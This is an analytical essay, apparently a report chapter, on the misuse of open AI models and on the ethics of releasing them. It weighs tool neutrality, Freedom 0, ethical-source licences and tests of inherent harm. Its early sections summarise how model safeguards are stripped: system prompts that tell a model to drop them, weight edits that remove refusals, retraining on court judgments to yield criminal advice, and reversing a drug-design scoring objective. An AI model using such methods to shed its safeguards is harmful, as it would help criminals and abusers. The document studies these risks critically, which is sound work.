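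The 7.5% can't be applied to all 175,108 machines, because three-quarters of the prompts were hidden and people with something to hide may be more or less careful than everyone else. The figure also describes what the instructions could enable, which is a looser standard than evidence of a crime. In a narrower count, SentinelOne found that at least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard prompt that explicitly told the model to drop its safeguards. SentinelOne calls this a minimum because it covers only the prompts that researchers could see.

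Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal". But *Silent Brothers* is mostly about what attackers could do with these machines, and it doesn't count actual attacks.

### Models that never refuse

Telling a model to ignore its safeguards doesn't always overcome its trained refusals, but someone who has the weights can edit them to remove its tendency to refuse. This once took an expert, but free software now automates the work and can finish within minutes on a cheap laptop.

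The supply of altered models has grown quickly as a result. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one such method in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Several listings may be versions of the same original model, and the count leaves out models that people altered and kept to themselves.

NPR found only anecdotal evidence of how people use these models. Some X users said they had made pornography with them. A person in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State group claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about attacking a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls was advised to use software that removes a model's refusals. None of these accounts shows that an attack or a fraud took place.

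The same models have legitimate uses. Security researchers need a model that will discuss malicious code, and police may want to simulate how terrorists would plan an attack. A model that refuses these requests is of little help in preventing crime.

Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US government-supported counterterrorism centre, worries less about the information these models provide than about their tone. Hunter has seen altered models respond to a bomb plan with cheerful encouragement, and fears the effect on someone who has nobody else to talk to. This would be a separate danger from the one most safety tests look for, because a model can encourage violence without providing useful information about explosives.

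### Criminal advice from court records

A model has to be retrained to learn anything new, since removing its refusals doesn't teach it anything. In *On the Consideration of AI Openness*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested how much retraining could add. Their raw material was court judgments from South Korea, which the courts publish so that citizens can see how the law works. These judgments often describe in detail how a crime was committed and why the judge reduced the sentence.

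The researchers turned 200 court judgments into questions and answers that a criminal might want. They also used an existing collection of about 29,000 question-and-answer pairs, many of them unethical, on subjects such as racism, drugs and gambling. They retrained a small open model on the court data, the general collection, or both. Lawyers marked its answers to 16 questions about crime. A lower ethics score means the model was more willing to give unethical answers.

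| Version of the small model | Ethics | Informativeness | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As released | 4.4 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Retrained on court data | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Retrained on the general collection | 1.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Retrained on both | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

The general collection made the model unethical but no more informative. The court data made it somewhat more informative, but with only 200 examples its writing became incoherent. The version trained on both was willing, informative and readable. With only 16 questions, the exact scores mean little, but the pattern suggests that willingness and knowledge are separate and that a harmful model needs both.

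For a larger test, the researchers prepared 600 examples from fraud cases and used three open models, the largest being Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2. They asked 100 questions covering 45 types of crime, most of which were absent from the new training data. GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model, marked the answers for informativeness, and its score for Qwen2 rose from 1.56 to 4.84 out of 5 after retraining on both kinds of data. A lawyer who marked the same number of answers gave 1.15 before retraining and 2.90 after.

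This disagreement matters because a 3 on the marking scale means that the information is fairly specific but easy to find, for instance with an internet search, while a 4 means that it includes details the public can't easily get. GPT-4o's marks therefore imply that the retrained model gave such details, but the lawyer's marks imply that its average answer was no more useful than an internet search.

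Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's generous scoring of refusals. That could explain the small gap for the original model, which often refused, but it doesn't easily explain the gap of almost two points for a model they had trained to comply. They conclude that the retrained models provide specialised knowledge that is difficult for the public to obtain. The lawyer's average supports only the weaker claim that retraining turned a model that often refused into one that gives usable criminal advice, much of which a determined person could have found anyway.

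The larger model also needed less specialised training. When the researchers trained Qwen2 on the general collection alone, the score GPT-4o gave it rose from 1.56 to 3.90, so most of the gain came without any court data. Presumably a large model's original training data already covers a good deal about fraud. If this holds more widely, removing refusals will matter more and specialised retraining less as open models become more knowledgeable. However, no lawyer marked that version, and GPT-4o marked leniently.

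Retraining can also remove safeguards by accident. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which even harmless training data made models less safe. A company that retrains an open model for customer service could, without meaning to, make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and then pass the altered model on to others.

### Reversing an objective

Some AI systems produce many candidates and score each one. Whoever controls the scoring decides what counts as success, and may be able to redirect a search for safe candidates toward dangerous ones.

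*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example. For a conference on the misuse of new technologies, the researchers took a company's drug-design software, which normally penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic, and made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the design stage, but it didn't test the harder stages of producing a molecule and using it as a weapon.

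The company's software was private, but it relied on open-source code and public data, so others could build something similar. No safeguard failed, and the software needed no extra training on poisons, because it already had to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them. This makes it unusually hard to prevent someone from reversing the software's objective. An image model can still be good if its developer leaves pornography out of the training data, but a drug-design system trained without toxicity data would be worse at designing drugs.

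Developers of open biological models have tried to limit misuse by leaving some material out of the training data. When the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released the genome model Evo 2 in 2025, it excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. NPR reports that early research on filtering has had some success with other AI models, which gave harmful information less often when trained without material on biological weapons. Such filtering works best where dangerous knowledge is separate from useful knowledge. Even then, it may make a model less useful, because vaccine researchers also need to understand viruses.

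### Victims and added crimes

Researchers can count models, downloads and website visits because hosts and search tools display the numbers. These figures measure supply and interest, but they can't measure how many people a model has harmed. Someone could harass an entire school class with a single likeness model, or download hundreds and use none of them.

Reports of abuse are more direct evidence of harm, but they combine different kinds of cases. Kamachee and colleagues cite the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, whose tip line received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These include guides to grooming children as well as images. In Britain, children can use the Report Remove service to stop sexual images of themselves from spreading. They made 420 reports about images they believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with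 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software. Reports can also rise because more children have heard of the service.

Researchers can count victims when they know whom to look for. Ding and colleagues report that in 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, searched eleven deepfake websites for members of the US Congress and found 26 of them, including 25 women. Nobody can do the same for schoolchildren or private individuals, and many victims will never learn that the images exist.

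Nobody has counted the crimes that would not have happened without open models. Such a count would help measure the marginal risk of a release, which is the harm it adds to what people could already do by other means. A fraudster with an altered language model might otherwise have used a search engine, and the lawyer's marks in the Korean study suggest that the difference may be modest. The added harm is probably larger for sexual images, because a teenager who could never have made a convincing fake by hand can now make one in minutes. To measure that harm, researchers would need to know how many of those teenagers would have found another tool.

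## The argument that a tool is neutral

People who build open tools often answer reports of abuse by saying that a tool is neither good nor bad in itself. Philosophers call this the value-neutrality thesis. Applied to a face-swapping program, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can use the program well, for satire or film effects, or badly, to put a stranger's face into pornography.
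2. The user chooses between these uses.
3. Responsibility follows choice.
4. So when a user makes the pornography, neither the program nor its developers are at fault.

The argument that a tool is neutral looks stronger than it is because people use "neutral" for three different claims: that a tool has no intentions, that it suits all uses equally, and that its makers are not responsible for what users do with it. A face-swapping program has no intentions, but it could still make one use much easier than another, and its developers could still be wrong to release it.

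### Inside a face-swapping project

The face-swapping project that Widder and colleagues studied began when its first leader copied an anonymous Reddit user's code to GitHub. Later leaders rewrote the code and released it under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use a program for any purpose and requires people who distribute modified versions to offer the same terms. The project's chat rooms and forum often had more than 500 users online at once.

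The researchers chose this project because its leaders had taken a public stand on ethics. The leaders helped write the recruitment message, and one of them posted it on the chat server. Eleven people completed interviews, most of which lasted about an hour. The participants included programmers, moderators, hobbyists and professional users. All identified as men, and most lived in the United States or Europe.

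Many felt Freedom 0 left them no control over what users did. One leader lamented that free software comes with no restrictions and "we can't do anything about that", although he had helped choose the licence. By the time of the interviews, changing the licence would have required the consent of many anonymous past contributors. A moderator thought abandoning open source would "kill the project".

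The leaders had discussed adding a filter against pornography, or a watermark to identify the videos as fakes. Many participants saw no point, since anyone could remove such features. Others felt that forcing them on users would invade the users' own computers. One leader feared that people would move to a copy of the program run by a community without any ethical rules.

Several participants defended the program as just a tool. One said that nobody blames the makers of paint and canvas for an offensive painting, or blames Photoshop when someone uses it to put one person's face on another's body. Another admitted that face-swapping could do more harm than Photoshop, but would still leave its use to each person's conscience.

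Some went further and argued that the public needs to see more deepfakes. They called this inoculation, reasoning that people who have seen many fakes will stop believing every video. One participant thought that if only a few rich experts had Photoshop, people would be easier to fool with a doctored photograph.

Inoculation might reduce the harm from fake news, but a pornographic deepfake harms the woman in it even when viewers know it is fake. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which 96% of deepfakes found online were non-consensual pornography, so inoculation would not address most of the problem.

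Other participants thought people worried too much, because a convincing deepfake took skill, patience and expensive hardware. One had put President Biden's face on the singer from an internet meme. The result wasn't very good, and he doubted that anyone with a political agenda would put in much more effort. A minor contributor guessed that the leaders kept the program difficult to keep out people with bad intentions. But one participant said he worked on the project to make machine learning as accessible as possible, and the leaders were trying to make the results more realistic. They were therefore working to remove the difficulty that others relied on as a safeguard.

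This defence also conflicts with the comparison to paint, because if a difficult program keeps abusers away, its design affects what people do with it. One participant thought a built-in restriction would stop many people who want to make pornography, since they "just want the end result", though it would not stop a very good programmer.

The project's leaders tried to discourage abuse. Their project page carried a statement against swapping faces without consent or hiding that a video was fake. The leaders refused to help anyone make pornographic deepfakes and banned people who asked. They applied the rule to consensual pornography too, because they couldn't check who had consented. The program was hard to use, so refusing help made abuse harder, but one leader acknowledged that people making such videos wouldn't tell him.

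The project's leaders had mixed motives for their public statements. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put it behind a login page. One leader said the statements were a response to such measures. A leader also said he wouldn't feel particularly bad if someone used the program for something he disagreed with, but that it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached.

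One leader sometimes learned from crash logs that people were using the program for pornography. He tried not to read those details and kept using the logs to fix bugs, though he admitted one could argue that he should ban the users. The logs may not have shown whether the people in the videos had consented. Developers of open tools usually excuse themselves by saying they can't see what users do, but this leader had chosen not to look. His fixes also made the program more reliable for the people whose use he disapproved of.

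Eleven volunteers can't show how common these views are. They may also have described their conduct too favourably, although the researchers also observed some of the project's online discussions. Developers recruited through a project with a public ethics policy are probably more scrupulous than most. None of the eleven was a woman, although women are the main targets of deepfake pornography.

### Whether a tool can favour a use

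Few philosophers now defend neutrality at length. The main exception is Joseph Pitt, in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). Boaz Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. If an object contained a value in any interesting sense, people could find it by examining the object. They can't, so objects contain values only in a trivial sense, if at all. The trivial sense is that engineers, like everyone else, weigh things such as cost against safety when they make decisions.

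Pitt directs this argument at an example from Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). According to Winner, the New York planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches so that buses couldn't pass, which kept out Black residents who relied on public transport. Pitt asks where on the blueprint anyone can see the racism, since the height of the bridge is just a number, like the depth of the roadbed. The same object can also mean different things to different people. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees a route to a professional career.

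Historians dispute Winner's account of the bridges, but there are other examples of the same point. Some cities put bars across benches so that homeless people can't lie down. Under Miller's proposed test, an object embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The furnaces in Nazi death camps pass this test. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and, unlike furnaces for ordinary funerals, didn't keep each person's ashes separate.

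Miller also answers the charge of triviality. Moses's decision would matter less if its effects had ended with him, but a bridge goes on stopping buses long after public opinion has changed. A model that thousands of people have downloaded also goes on having effects after opinion changes.

By this test, the 2019 undressing app that worked only on women was not neutral, because it is hard to think of a harmless reason to build it that way. The test is much less useful for judging a general face-swapping program, because the same features help both pornographers and film-makers.

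In *Technology and Neutrality* (2023), Sybren Heyndels agrees that technology is not neutral but thinks Miller gives some wrong reasons for this. Miller argues, for example, that values in technology work best when people don't notice them. Pitt could accept this, because something hard to notice can still be found. Heyndels thinks the real mistake is treating a bridge as only a physical object with a height and a weight, when it also has functions that researchers can discover from historical records or evidence of how people use it.

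A tool's functions needn't match what its inventor wanted. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel didn't intend dynamite for killing people, but people have used it for that. Sometimes nobody intends the effect, as when an HP camera tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

Heyndels also points out that the neutrality thesis is a strong claim. Its defenders hold that technology *cannot* embody values, so a single counterexample refutes it. The death-camp furnaces are such a counterexample, but they don't show whether a face-swapping program is neutral, so critics still have to examine the program itself.

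Michael Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, offers a way to attribute moral values to a tool without asking what its designer intended. Outsiders often can't discover a designer's intentions, and those intentions don't change when people find new uses for the object. Klenk looks instead at what a tool makes possible for particular people in particular circumstances. On this account, an AK-47 is morally bad because it lets people kill easily, whatever its designer had in mind.

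One objection is that almost anything can kill. Klenk mentions a comic film in which a murderer uses a spoon and takes years to succeed. Klenk distinguishes the spoon from the rifle by asking how many people the tool enables to do the harmful thing, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are in which they would succeed.

These questions help explain why the comparison with paint fails. Paint, face-swapping programs and nudification apps can all be used to make a realistic nude of a stranger. But few people can paint well enough to do so, while face-swapping programs make it possible for more people and nudification apps for almost anyone.

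Klenk's account has weaknesses too. Klenk concedes that defining "normal" circumstances probably requires a value judgement, so people who disagree about a tool may be disagreeing about what is normal. Fabio Tollon (2022), in *Artifacts and affordances*, considers the account insufficient and would also grade the possibilities a tool offers by their force. And a general AI model makes so many good and bad actions easier that knowing each of them doesn't settle how to judge the model as a whole. A defender of neutrality might reply that the good and bad values cancel out, but Heyndels doubts that such a calculation makes sense or that, if it did, the values would always balance.

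The first premise therefore holds, but it does little to show that tools are neutral, because nearly every tool has good and bad uses. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 4*, a podcast interview, Widder points out that one can throw a gun like a frisbee or kill someone with a frisbee, but that neither works well. The argument for neutrality also requires that a tool make its good and bad uses about equally easy, which is false for many tools.

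### What the user chooses

The second premise is harder to reject, because a person who makes a sexual image of a classmate has plainly chosen to do it. Bruno Latour, in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999), accepts that people make choices but argues that tools change those choices. He discusses the slogan "guns kill people" and the reply from the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, that people do the killing. Both sides assume that the person and the gun each have a fixed character, but Latour thinks that they change each other. An angry person who wants only to hurt an enemy may want to kill once they are holding a gun.

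People's experiences of carrying a gun vary, and these accounts are examples rather than evidence. Miller carried a rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada's memoir of carrying a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx. Canada felt like a superhero, and knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it.

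Something similar could happen with image tools. A teenager who would never have spent weeks learning to fake a photograph might do it on impulse with an app. The teenager is still responsible, but the app may have influenced the decision as well as the means of carrying it out.

The premise is also weaker for systems that make some decisions themselves. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, notes that autonomous weapons can kill without a person pulling the trigger. A face-swapping program is different because a user picks the face and the video.

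### What the maker chooses

Responsibility follows choice, and developers make choices as well as users. Developers decide what data to train a model on, which features to add, whether to publish the result and whom to help afterwards. The leader who kept fixing crashes made a choice too. Blaming him for it doesn't mean blaming the user less, because each can be fully responsible for their own part in the same harm.

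Pitt worries that people who deny neutrality will blame machines for their own actions. Latour gives some grounds for this worry by arguing that responsibility must be shared among all the people and things involved. Heyndels avoids the problem by assigning responsibility only to people. On this view, saying that a tool embodies a value reminds us that someone made it. Its designers can be at fault even without bad intentions, if they should have known what the tool would do.

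People can also claim that a tool is neutral to avoid blame. Miller gives the example of arms companies that say they merely supply neutral tools. A more extreme case is Albert Speer, the Nazi architect and armaments minister, who presented himself at the Nuremberg trials as a man concerned only with technical matters. Speer later wrote that he had exploited technicians' blind devotion to their tasks, and that they had no scruples because technology seemed neutral.

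The argument's conclusion doesn't follow, because the maker of a neutral tool could still be at fault. A kitchen knife is made for cooking, but a shopkeeper does wrong by selling one to a customer who has just threatened to stab someone. How much blame a developer deserves depends on what they knew, what they intended and what they could have done differently.

### The case for Freedom 0

A better argument for letting people use software however they like is about who should have the power to decide, and it doesn't require tools to be neutral. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Richard Stallman starts from the principle that users should control their software rather than be controlled by it. A developer who attaches conditions to a program's use takes back some of that control.

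Stallman's organisation, the Free Software Foundation, opposes even a licence that forbids torture. Widder summarises its reasoning in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* The Foundation argues that such a licence would be unenforceable. Even if it could be enforced, other developers would add their own conditions, such as bans on using software in meat production or in war. Because programs often combine code from many projects, users could find it practically impossible to comply with every condition and might turn to proprietary software instead. The Open Source Initiative accepts that giving everyone freedom "means giving evil people freedom, too".

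The objection about conflicting conditions is serious. People disagree about war and meat, and a programmer has no special authority to settle those disagreements for everyone who uses the code. Governments can forbid torture whatever software the torturer uses, and Freedom 0 doesn't prevent this. But relying on the law leaves victims unprotected where no law exists yet or the police can't find the offender.

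Freedom 0 also requires less of developers than the leaders of the face-swapping project thought. According to the GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, developers mistreat users by distributing a program without the four freedoms, but they mistreat nobody by keeping a program private. A developer who expects people to use a tool mainly for abuse can therefore decline to release it without violating free software principles. Developers may also refuse to provide technical help or build a feature.

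Philipp Emanuel Weidmann combines the argument about power with the claim that tools are neutral. He developed Heretic, a program that removes refusals from open-weight models. In May 2026 he told NPR that AI models resemble search engines, and that criminals use them because they are "tools". He also objected that a few large companies decide what a model may say, which in his view creates a stifling intellectual climate. He warned that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, they would keep their power forever.

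These claims don't fit together well. If a model's refusals can stifle what people think about, its design influences its users and it isn't neutral. Weidmann's worry about power is more persuasive without the claim that tools are neutral. It is strongest for refusals on politics or other subjects where a company might impose its opinions. It is much weaker for a refusal to make a nude image of a classmate, since the company gains little power over anyone by refusing and the classmate has a clear interest in being left alone.

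### The ethical-source movement

Some open-source developers reject Freedom 0 because they don't want to work for causes they consider wrong. In *A Six-Month Retrospective on Ethical Open Source*, the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke (2020) traces their movement to a dispute in September 2019. Critics had publicised a contract between the software company Chef and ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Seth Vargo, a former Chef employee, had written open-source tools that worked with the company's software. He deleted them so that ICE could not benefit from his work, and software builds around the world began to fail.

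GitHub restored the code within hours, under Chef's name. Vargo had given others the right to use his work and couldn't revoke that right when he learned who was using the code.

Two days after the critics publicised the contract, Ehmke introduced the Hippocratic License. It adapts a common open-source licence but forbids using the code to violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its website carried the statement "There is no neutral position." The wider ethical-source movement holds that software freedom should never take priority over human freedom, and that developers should have a say in how their work is used.

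Ehmke illustrates this with a parable adapted from the computing pioneer Edmund Berkeley. A rich stranger offers a locksmith a fortune to open a safe without asking who owns it. The locksmith takes the job, partly because he expects the stranger to hire someone else if he refuses. The safe contains plans for a superweapon, and the stranger uses the weapon to conquer the world.

The locksmith parable fits a company with a suspicious customer better than it fits most open-source developers. The locksmith met his client, who insisted on blindfolding him. Someone who publishes code may never learn who uses it, so they would have to decide whether to release it when they know much less. The leader with the crash logs was closer to the locksmith's position.

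Ehmke's Hippocratic License partly answers the objection that nobody should decide which purposes are acceptable, because it relies on an international declaration rather than one programmer's opinions. People would still disagree about how to apply it. Vargo thought Chef was helping ICE do evil, but Chef's chief executive told employees that it was neither appropriate nor practical to choose which US agencies to serve. If Chef's software had been under this licence, someone would have had to decide which of them was right.

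A deeper disagreement is about whose freedom matters. If a developer may keep a program from everyone, it seems odd that they may not keep it from torturers alone. Stallman's principle suggests the reply that a developer who withholds a program has no power over anyone, while one who releases it with conditions keeps some control over every user. This difference matters most to users with legitimate purposes who fear further restrictions, but it gives the victim of an abusive user no reason to prefer Freedom 0.

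Open-source developers remain divided. In early 2020 Ehmke and a colleague stood for the board of the Open Source Initiative on an ethical-source platform and lost, with support from 35% of its voting members. In the interview for Stack Overflow, Ehmke told Widder that misuse by companies may be more pressing than misuse by anonymous individuals, because companies employ lawyers who read licences. Most people who make deepfake pornography do not employ such lawyers.

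## What makes an application inherently harmful

The ethical-source movement wants to forbid harmful uses of a tool. Some critics go further and argue that nobody should build certain applications, even with good intentions. They often call these applications inherently harmful, but the phrase has at least four meanings, and an application that fits one may not fit another.

### Four definitions

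Each definition amounts to a test that an application can fail. It fails:

- the success test if doing its job successfully is itself a wrong
- the legitimate-use test if it has no substantial legitimate use
- the majority test if it has legitimate uses but harmful ones predominate in practice
- the containment test if its expected harm outweighs its benefit and nobody can contain that harm

Unlike the repair test, the success test checks whether the use is wrong. The satirical system for turning elderly people into food fails this test because it kills someone every time it works.

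Failing one of these tests is different from being dual-use. The drug-design software that proposed chemical weapons can also design medicines, which wrongs nobody. An application can also be high-risk without being inherently harmful. Software that calculates insulin doses could kill a patient if it makes a mistake, so a more accurate version is safer. But a more accurate version of an application that fails the success test is no better, and may be worse. EU law similarly prohibits some practices but lets developers sell high-risk systems that meet certain requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's main AI law, adds to the list of prohibited practices.

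The tests also differ in what could change a verdict. Under the success test, only a better moral argument could. A verdict could change under the legitimate-use test if someone finds a new use, under the majority test if the tool attracts different users, and under the containment test if someone invents a better safeguard. Strictly speaking, only the success test identifies harm inherent in the application. The others depend more on circumstances, although circumstances can be a good reason to ban something.

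### Six examples

| Application | Success test | Legitimate-use test | Majority test | Containment test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator of child sexual abuse material | Fails | Fails, unless a few authorised uses are substantial | Fails | Fails |
| Nudification tool | Fails without consent, passes with it | Probably fails | Almost certainly fails | Fails, unless it can verify consent |
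| General face-swapping software | Passes | Passes | Unknown | Disputed |
| Voice cloning | Passes | Passes | Unknown | Disputed |
| Tool that removes a model's refusals | Passes | Passes | Unknown | Depends on the model |
| Classifier that infers character or criminality from faces | Fails, if such judgements are unjust even when accurate | Fails, if it can't work | Fails, if its ordinary use is harmful | Probably fails |

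A tool that generates child sexual abuse material is the clearest case of an inherently harmful application. Children cannot consent, so asking permission can't make the images acceptable. Ding and colleagues note that people have stopped saying "child pornography" for the same reason.

Even this example has possible lawful uses. Under European Union rules, national law may allow the authorities to generate such material to investigate crime. Safety testers may also try to make a system produce it, to check that the system complies with the ban. But testers only need permission to probe other people's models, so they have no need for a purpose-built generator. Police might want one, but they could use it without releasing it. If any conceivable lawful use were enough to pass the legitimate-use test, nothing would fail, since even a counterfeiter's printing press could be used to train bank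 clerks. A few authorised uses that don't require a public release are therefore a poor reason to call a tool's legitimate use substantial.

Police work is a harder case for the success test. If making this material is always wrong, then officers who make it to catch abusers also do wrong. The best reply is probably that catching an abuser can justify an act that would otherwise be wrong, much as an officer may buy illegal drugs to arrest a dealer. That permission doesn't extend to other people or make the material less harmful.

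EU lawmakers argue that sexual images of an entirely invented child, which arguably have no victim, risk normalising sexual violence against children. This is a claim about effects, so judging these images harmful depends partly on evidence of those effects, which isn't needed to judge images of a real child.

Consent makes it harder to call the nudification tool inherently harmful. If an adult freely agrees to a realistic nude image of themselves, making it wrongs nobody, so the tool can work as intended without wronging anyone. Accordingly, the EU ban doesn't cover images made with the explicit consent of the person shown. Lawmakers also mention clothes try-on apps, anatomical simulations and the treatment of patients who can't consent in an emergency.

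Consent makes the image acceptable, but people seldom have a reason to use the tool for consensual images, since an adult who wants a nude photograph of themselves can usually take one. In the sample of Grok's public replies, few users appeared to be asking for a picture of themselves. Some of the other targets may have agreed, but a tool that undresses whoever appears in an uploaded photograph cannot check. A reliable consent check would make the tool much easier to defend, but would probably leave its developer with far fewer customers.

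General face-swapping software easily passes the success and legitimate-use tests. The developers interviewed by Widder and colleagues could point to art, education and political commentary as legitimate uses. The software does worse on the majority test, because of the 2019 study in which 96% of deepfakes found online were non-consensual pornography. But that study counted videos rather than uses of any one program, so it missed those that people made and kept private, whether harmless or abusive.

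Developers of open tools rarely have better data, and even with perfect data the majority test would ignore how much harm a tool does in total. Suppose a popular tool has a million uses, of which 1% are harmful, and an obscure one has 500 uses, all harmful. The popular tool does harm 10,000 times and the obscure one 500 times, but only the obscure one fails the test. The result can also change while the code stays the same. If many film studios took up face-swapping, abuse could become a minority of its uses even if the number of victims didn't fall. The majority test is therefore useful for deciding where to look for harm, but it is a poor definition of "inherent".

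Voice cloning similarly lets a person who is losing their speech to illness keep their own voice, but also lets a fraudster sound like someone's grandchild on the phone. Copying a voice doesn't wrong a speaker who agrees to it. Nobody can count the uses of a downloaded voice model, so its result on the majority test is unknown.

Removing a model's refusals does not in itself hurt anyone, and security researchers have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. How much harm follows depends on what the model can do. Removing refusals from a model that writes clumsy scam emails adds little danger, but removing them from one that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would add much more. The same tool could therefore pass the containment test today and fail it as open models improve.

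Whether a tool passes the containment test also depends on how developers release it. Voice-cloning software might pass as a hosted service, where the company can check that the speaker has agreed, but fail as a download, where the company can't check.

The verdict on face-swapping may depend on whether one judges a single app or all of them together. One leader of the face-swapping project discussed with Widder and colleagues the likelihood that people had used it to try to influence an election, and said these people would otherwise have used another app. If that is right, the project's marginal risk was small. But the developers of every rival app can say the same, so each app passes the containment test while the harm from all of them continues.

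### Model, adapter, app or act

A teenager might use an app to make a sexual image of a classmate. The app combines an open-weight model, which someone fine-tuned on pornography, with an adapter trained on the classmate's face. People could call the original model, the fine-tuned version, the adapter or the app inherently harmful, but some of these are much easier to condemn than others.

Broader tools are harder to call inherently harmful because they have more legitimate uses. Making a nude image of a classmate without their consent is the easiest case, since it has no harmless version. An app that does nothing except undress people is nearly as easy to judge. An adapter that reproduces the classmate's likeness is harder, because the same file could put the classmate on a birthday card. A fine-tuned model can depict invented people and consenting adults, and the original model it was built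 from can draw almost anything.

Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind these images into 11 categories, from training datasets to payment processors, and distinguish single-purpose nudification apps from general interfaces such as ChatGPT. They also show why one harmful part doesn't make a whole technology inherently harmful. Researchers have found pornography, non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material in general image datasets such as LAION-5B and ImageNet. That is a serious fault, but people can remove the images and still have a useful dataset.

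Ding and colleagues report that several US states have made it a crime to create AI-generated intimate images without clearly defining who in the supply chain counts as a creator. It could be a teenager using an app, the app maker or the developer of the original model.

If an application is described narrowly enough, calling it inherently harmful becomes trivial. "Face-swapping for non-consensual pornography" is harmful by definition, but that doesn't help the developer of a face-swapping program decide whether to release it. Sellers can also describe a tool too broadly, such as by calling a nudification tool a photo editor. A fairer approach is to look at the application as released, including its training data, features, default settings and advertising, and ask what those choices are useful for. By that standard, an adapter named after a private person and released with sexual sample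 images looks more like a nudification app than a general model.

This approach won't catch every harm, since people can combine parts that each have ordinary uses. Grok was a general chatbot whose image editor had many harmless uses. The EU ban therefore also covers some systems that aren't intended for making such images but lack reasonable safeguards against it. A developer can fix this by adding the safeguards, so the law treats these systems as unsafe versions of legitimate products.

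### Reading character from faces

Scholars who tell even well-meaning developers not to build something usually object to a broad category of application. Some argue that such applications can't work, and others that they harm people when they do. Better technology could answer the first objection but might make the second more urgent.

Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, make both objections. Physiognomy is the old practice of judging people's inner qualities by their appearance. Stark and Hutson apply the term to software that infers or ranks things like a person's character, abilities, race or future from their face, voice, walk or behaviour. They give the example of HireVue, a company whose automated job interviews analysed applicants' faces. HireVue announced in 2021 that it would stop analysing faces, but continued to analyse applicants' intonation and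 behaviour.

Stark and Hutson argue that nobody can reliably read character from appearance, and that it would be unjust to try. They call the combination of AI with the urge to judge people this way "intrinsically harmful". They want lawmakers to ban it, and they reject safeguards such as human review. They suggest that adding a human reviewer is like letting people measure skulls to grade one another's worth as long as a supervisor is present.

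In *The “Criminality from Face” Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues argue that any attempt to detect criminals from their faces is "necessarily doomed to fail". They attribute the apparent successes to badly designed experiments, and warn that believing in these successes could do great harm to society.

The evidence on personality is less one-sided. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) used AI to estimate five standard personality traits from photographs of 96,000 business-school graduates. The scores helped predict graduates' school rank, pay and career advancement, about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. Gizmodo called the study "AI phrenology", after the discredited practice of judging minds by skull shape.

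The study weakens the claim that such software can't predict anything, but it doesn't show that a face reveals character. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where two of the researchers work, reports several possible explanations, including that genes and hormones may influence both faces and personalities, and that how other people perceive a face may matter. If employers pay some people more because of how they look, software can predict pay from a photograph by detecting the employers' prejudice. A company that hired people on this basis would repeat the prejudice and so keep the prediction accurate.

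Guenzel and colleagues themselves warn that the growing use of this kind of software in hiring raises concerns about statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by the average for people like them. Their comparison with race is apt, because even if race predicts pay, that is hardly a reason to let employers hire by it.

So the objection that the software harms people when it works is safer, because it doesn't depend on whether later studies find the software accurate, but it is also less developed. Much of Stark and Hutson's case for injustice comes from the history of racist pseudoscience, and a defender could reply that an accurate test wouldn't be pseudoscience. The critics then need to explain why an employer may reject someone for a low test score but not for a trait accurately measured from their face. They could answer that people can study for a test and challenge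 its questions, but can do little to change their faces.

Stark and Hutson expect defenders to say that more data would improve the software, that a ban would stifle innovation, or that software could be less biased than people. They reply that data can't fix an unjust idea, that some innovation is worth stifling, and that phrenologists of the early twentieth century also believed they were removing bias from criminal justice.

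Stark and Hutson are less convincing on assistive technology. They point out that exam-monitoring software threatens the rights of disabled students, which is a good objection to exam monitoring but doesn't show what is wrong with software that tells a blind person that a friend is smiling. European data protection authorities, whom they cite with approval, wanted to prohibit software that infers emotions, except for some health purposes.

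Part of the difficulty is that Stark and Hutson's definition, taken literally, includes software that estimates a patient's body fat from a scan. They expect critics to accuse them of grouping benign technologies with harmful ones, and reply that many common technologies rely on physiognomic ideas. They add that they don't necessarily blame the developers. Their case for a total ban is much stronger for a criminality detector than for the category as a whole.

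### Recognising faces

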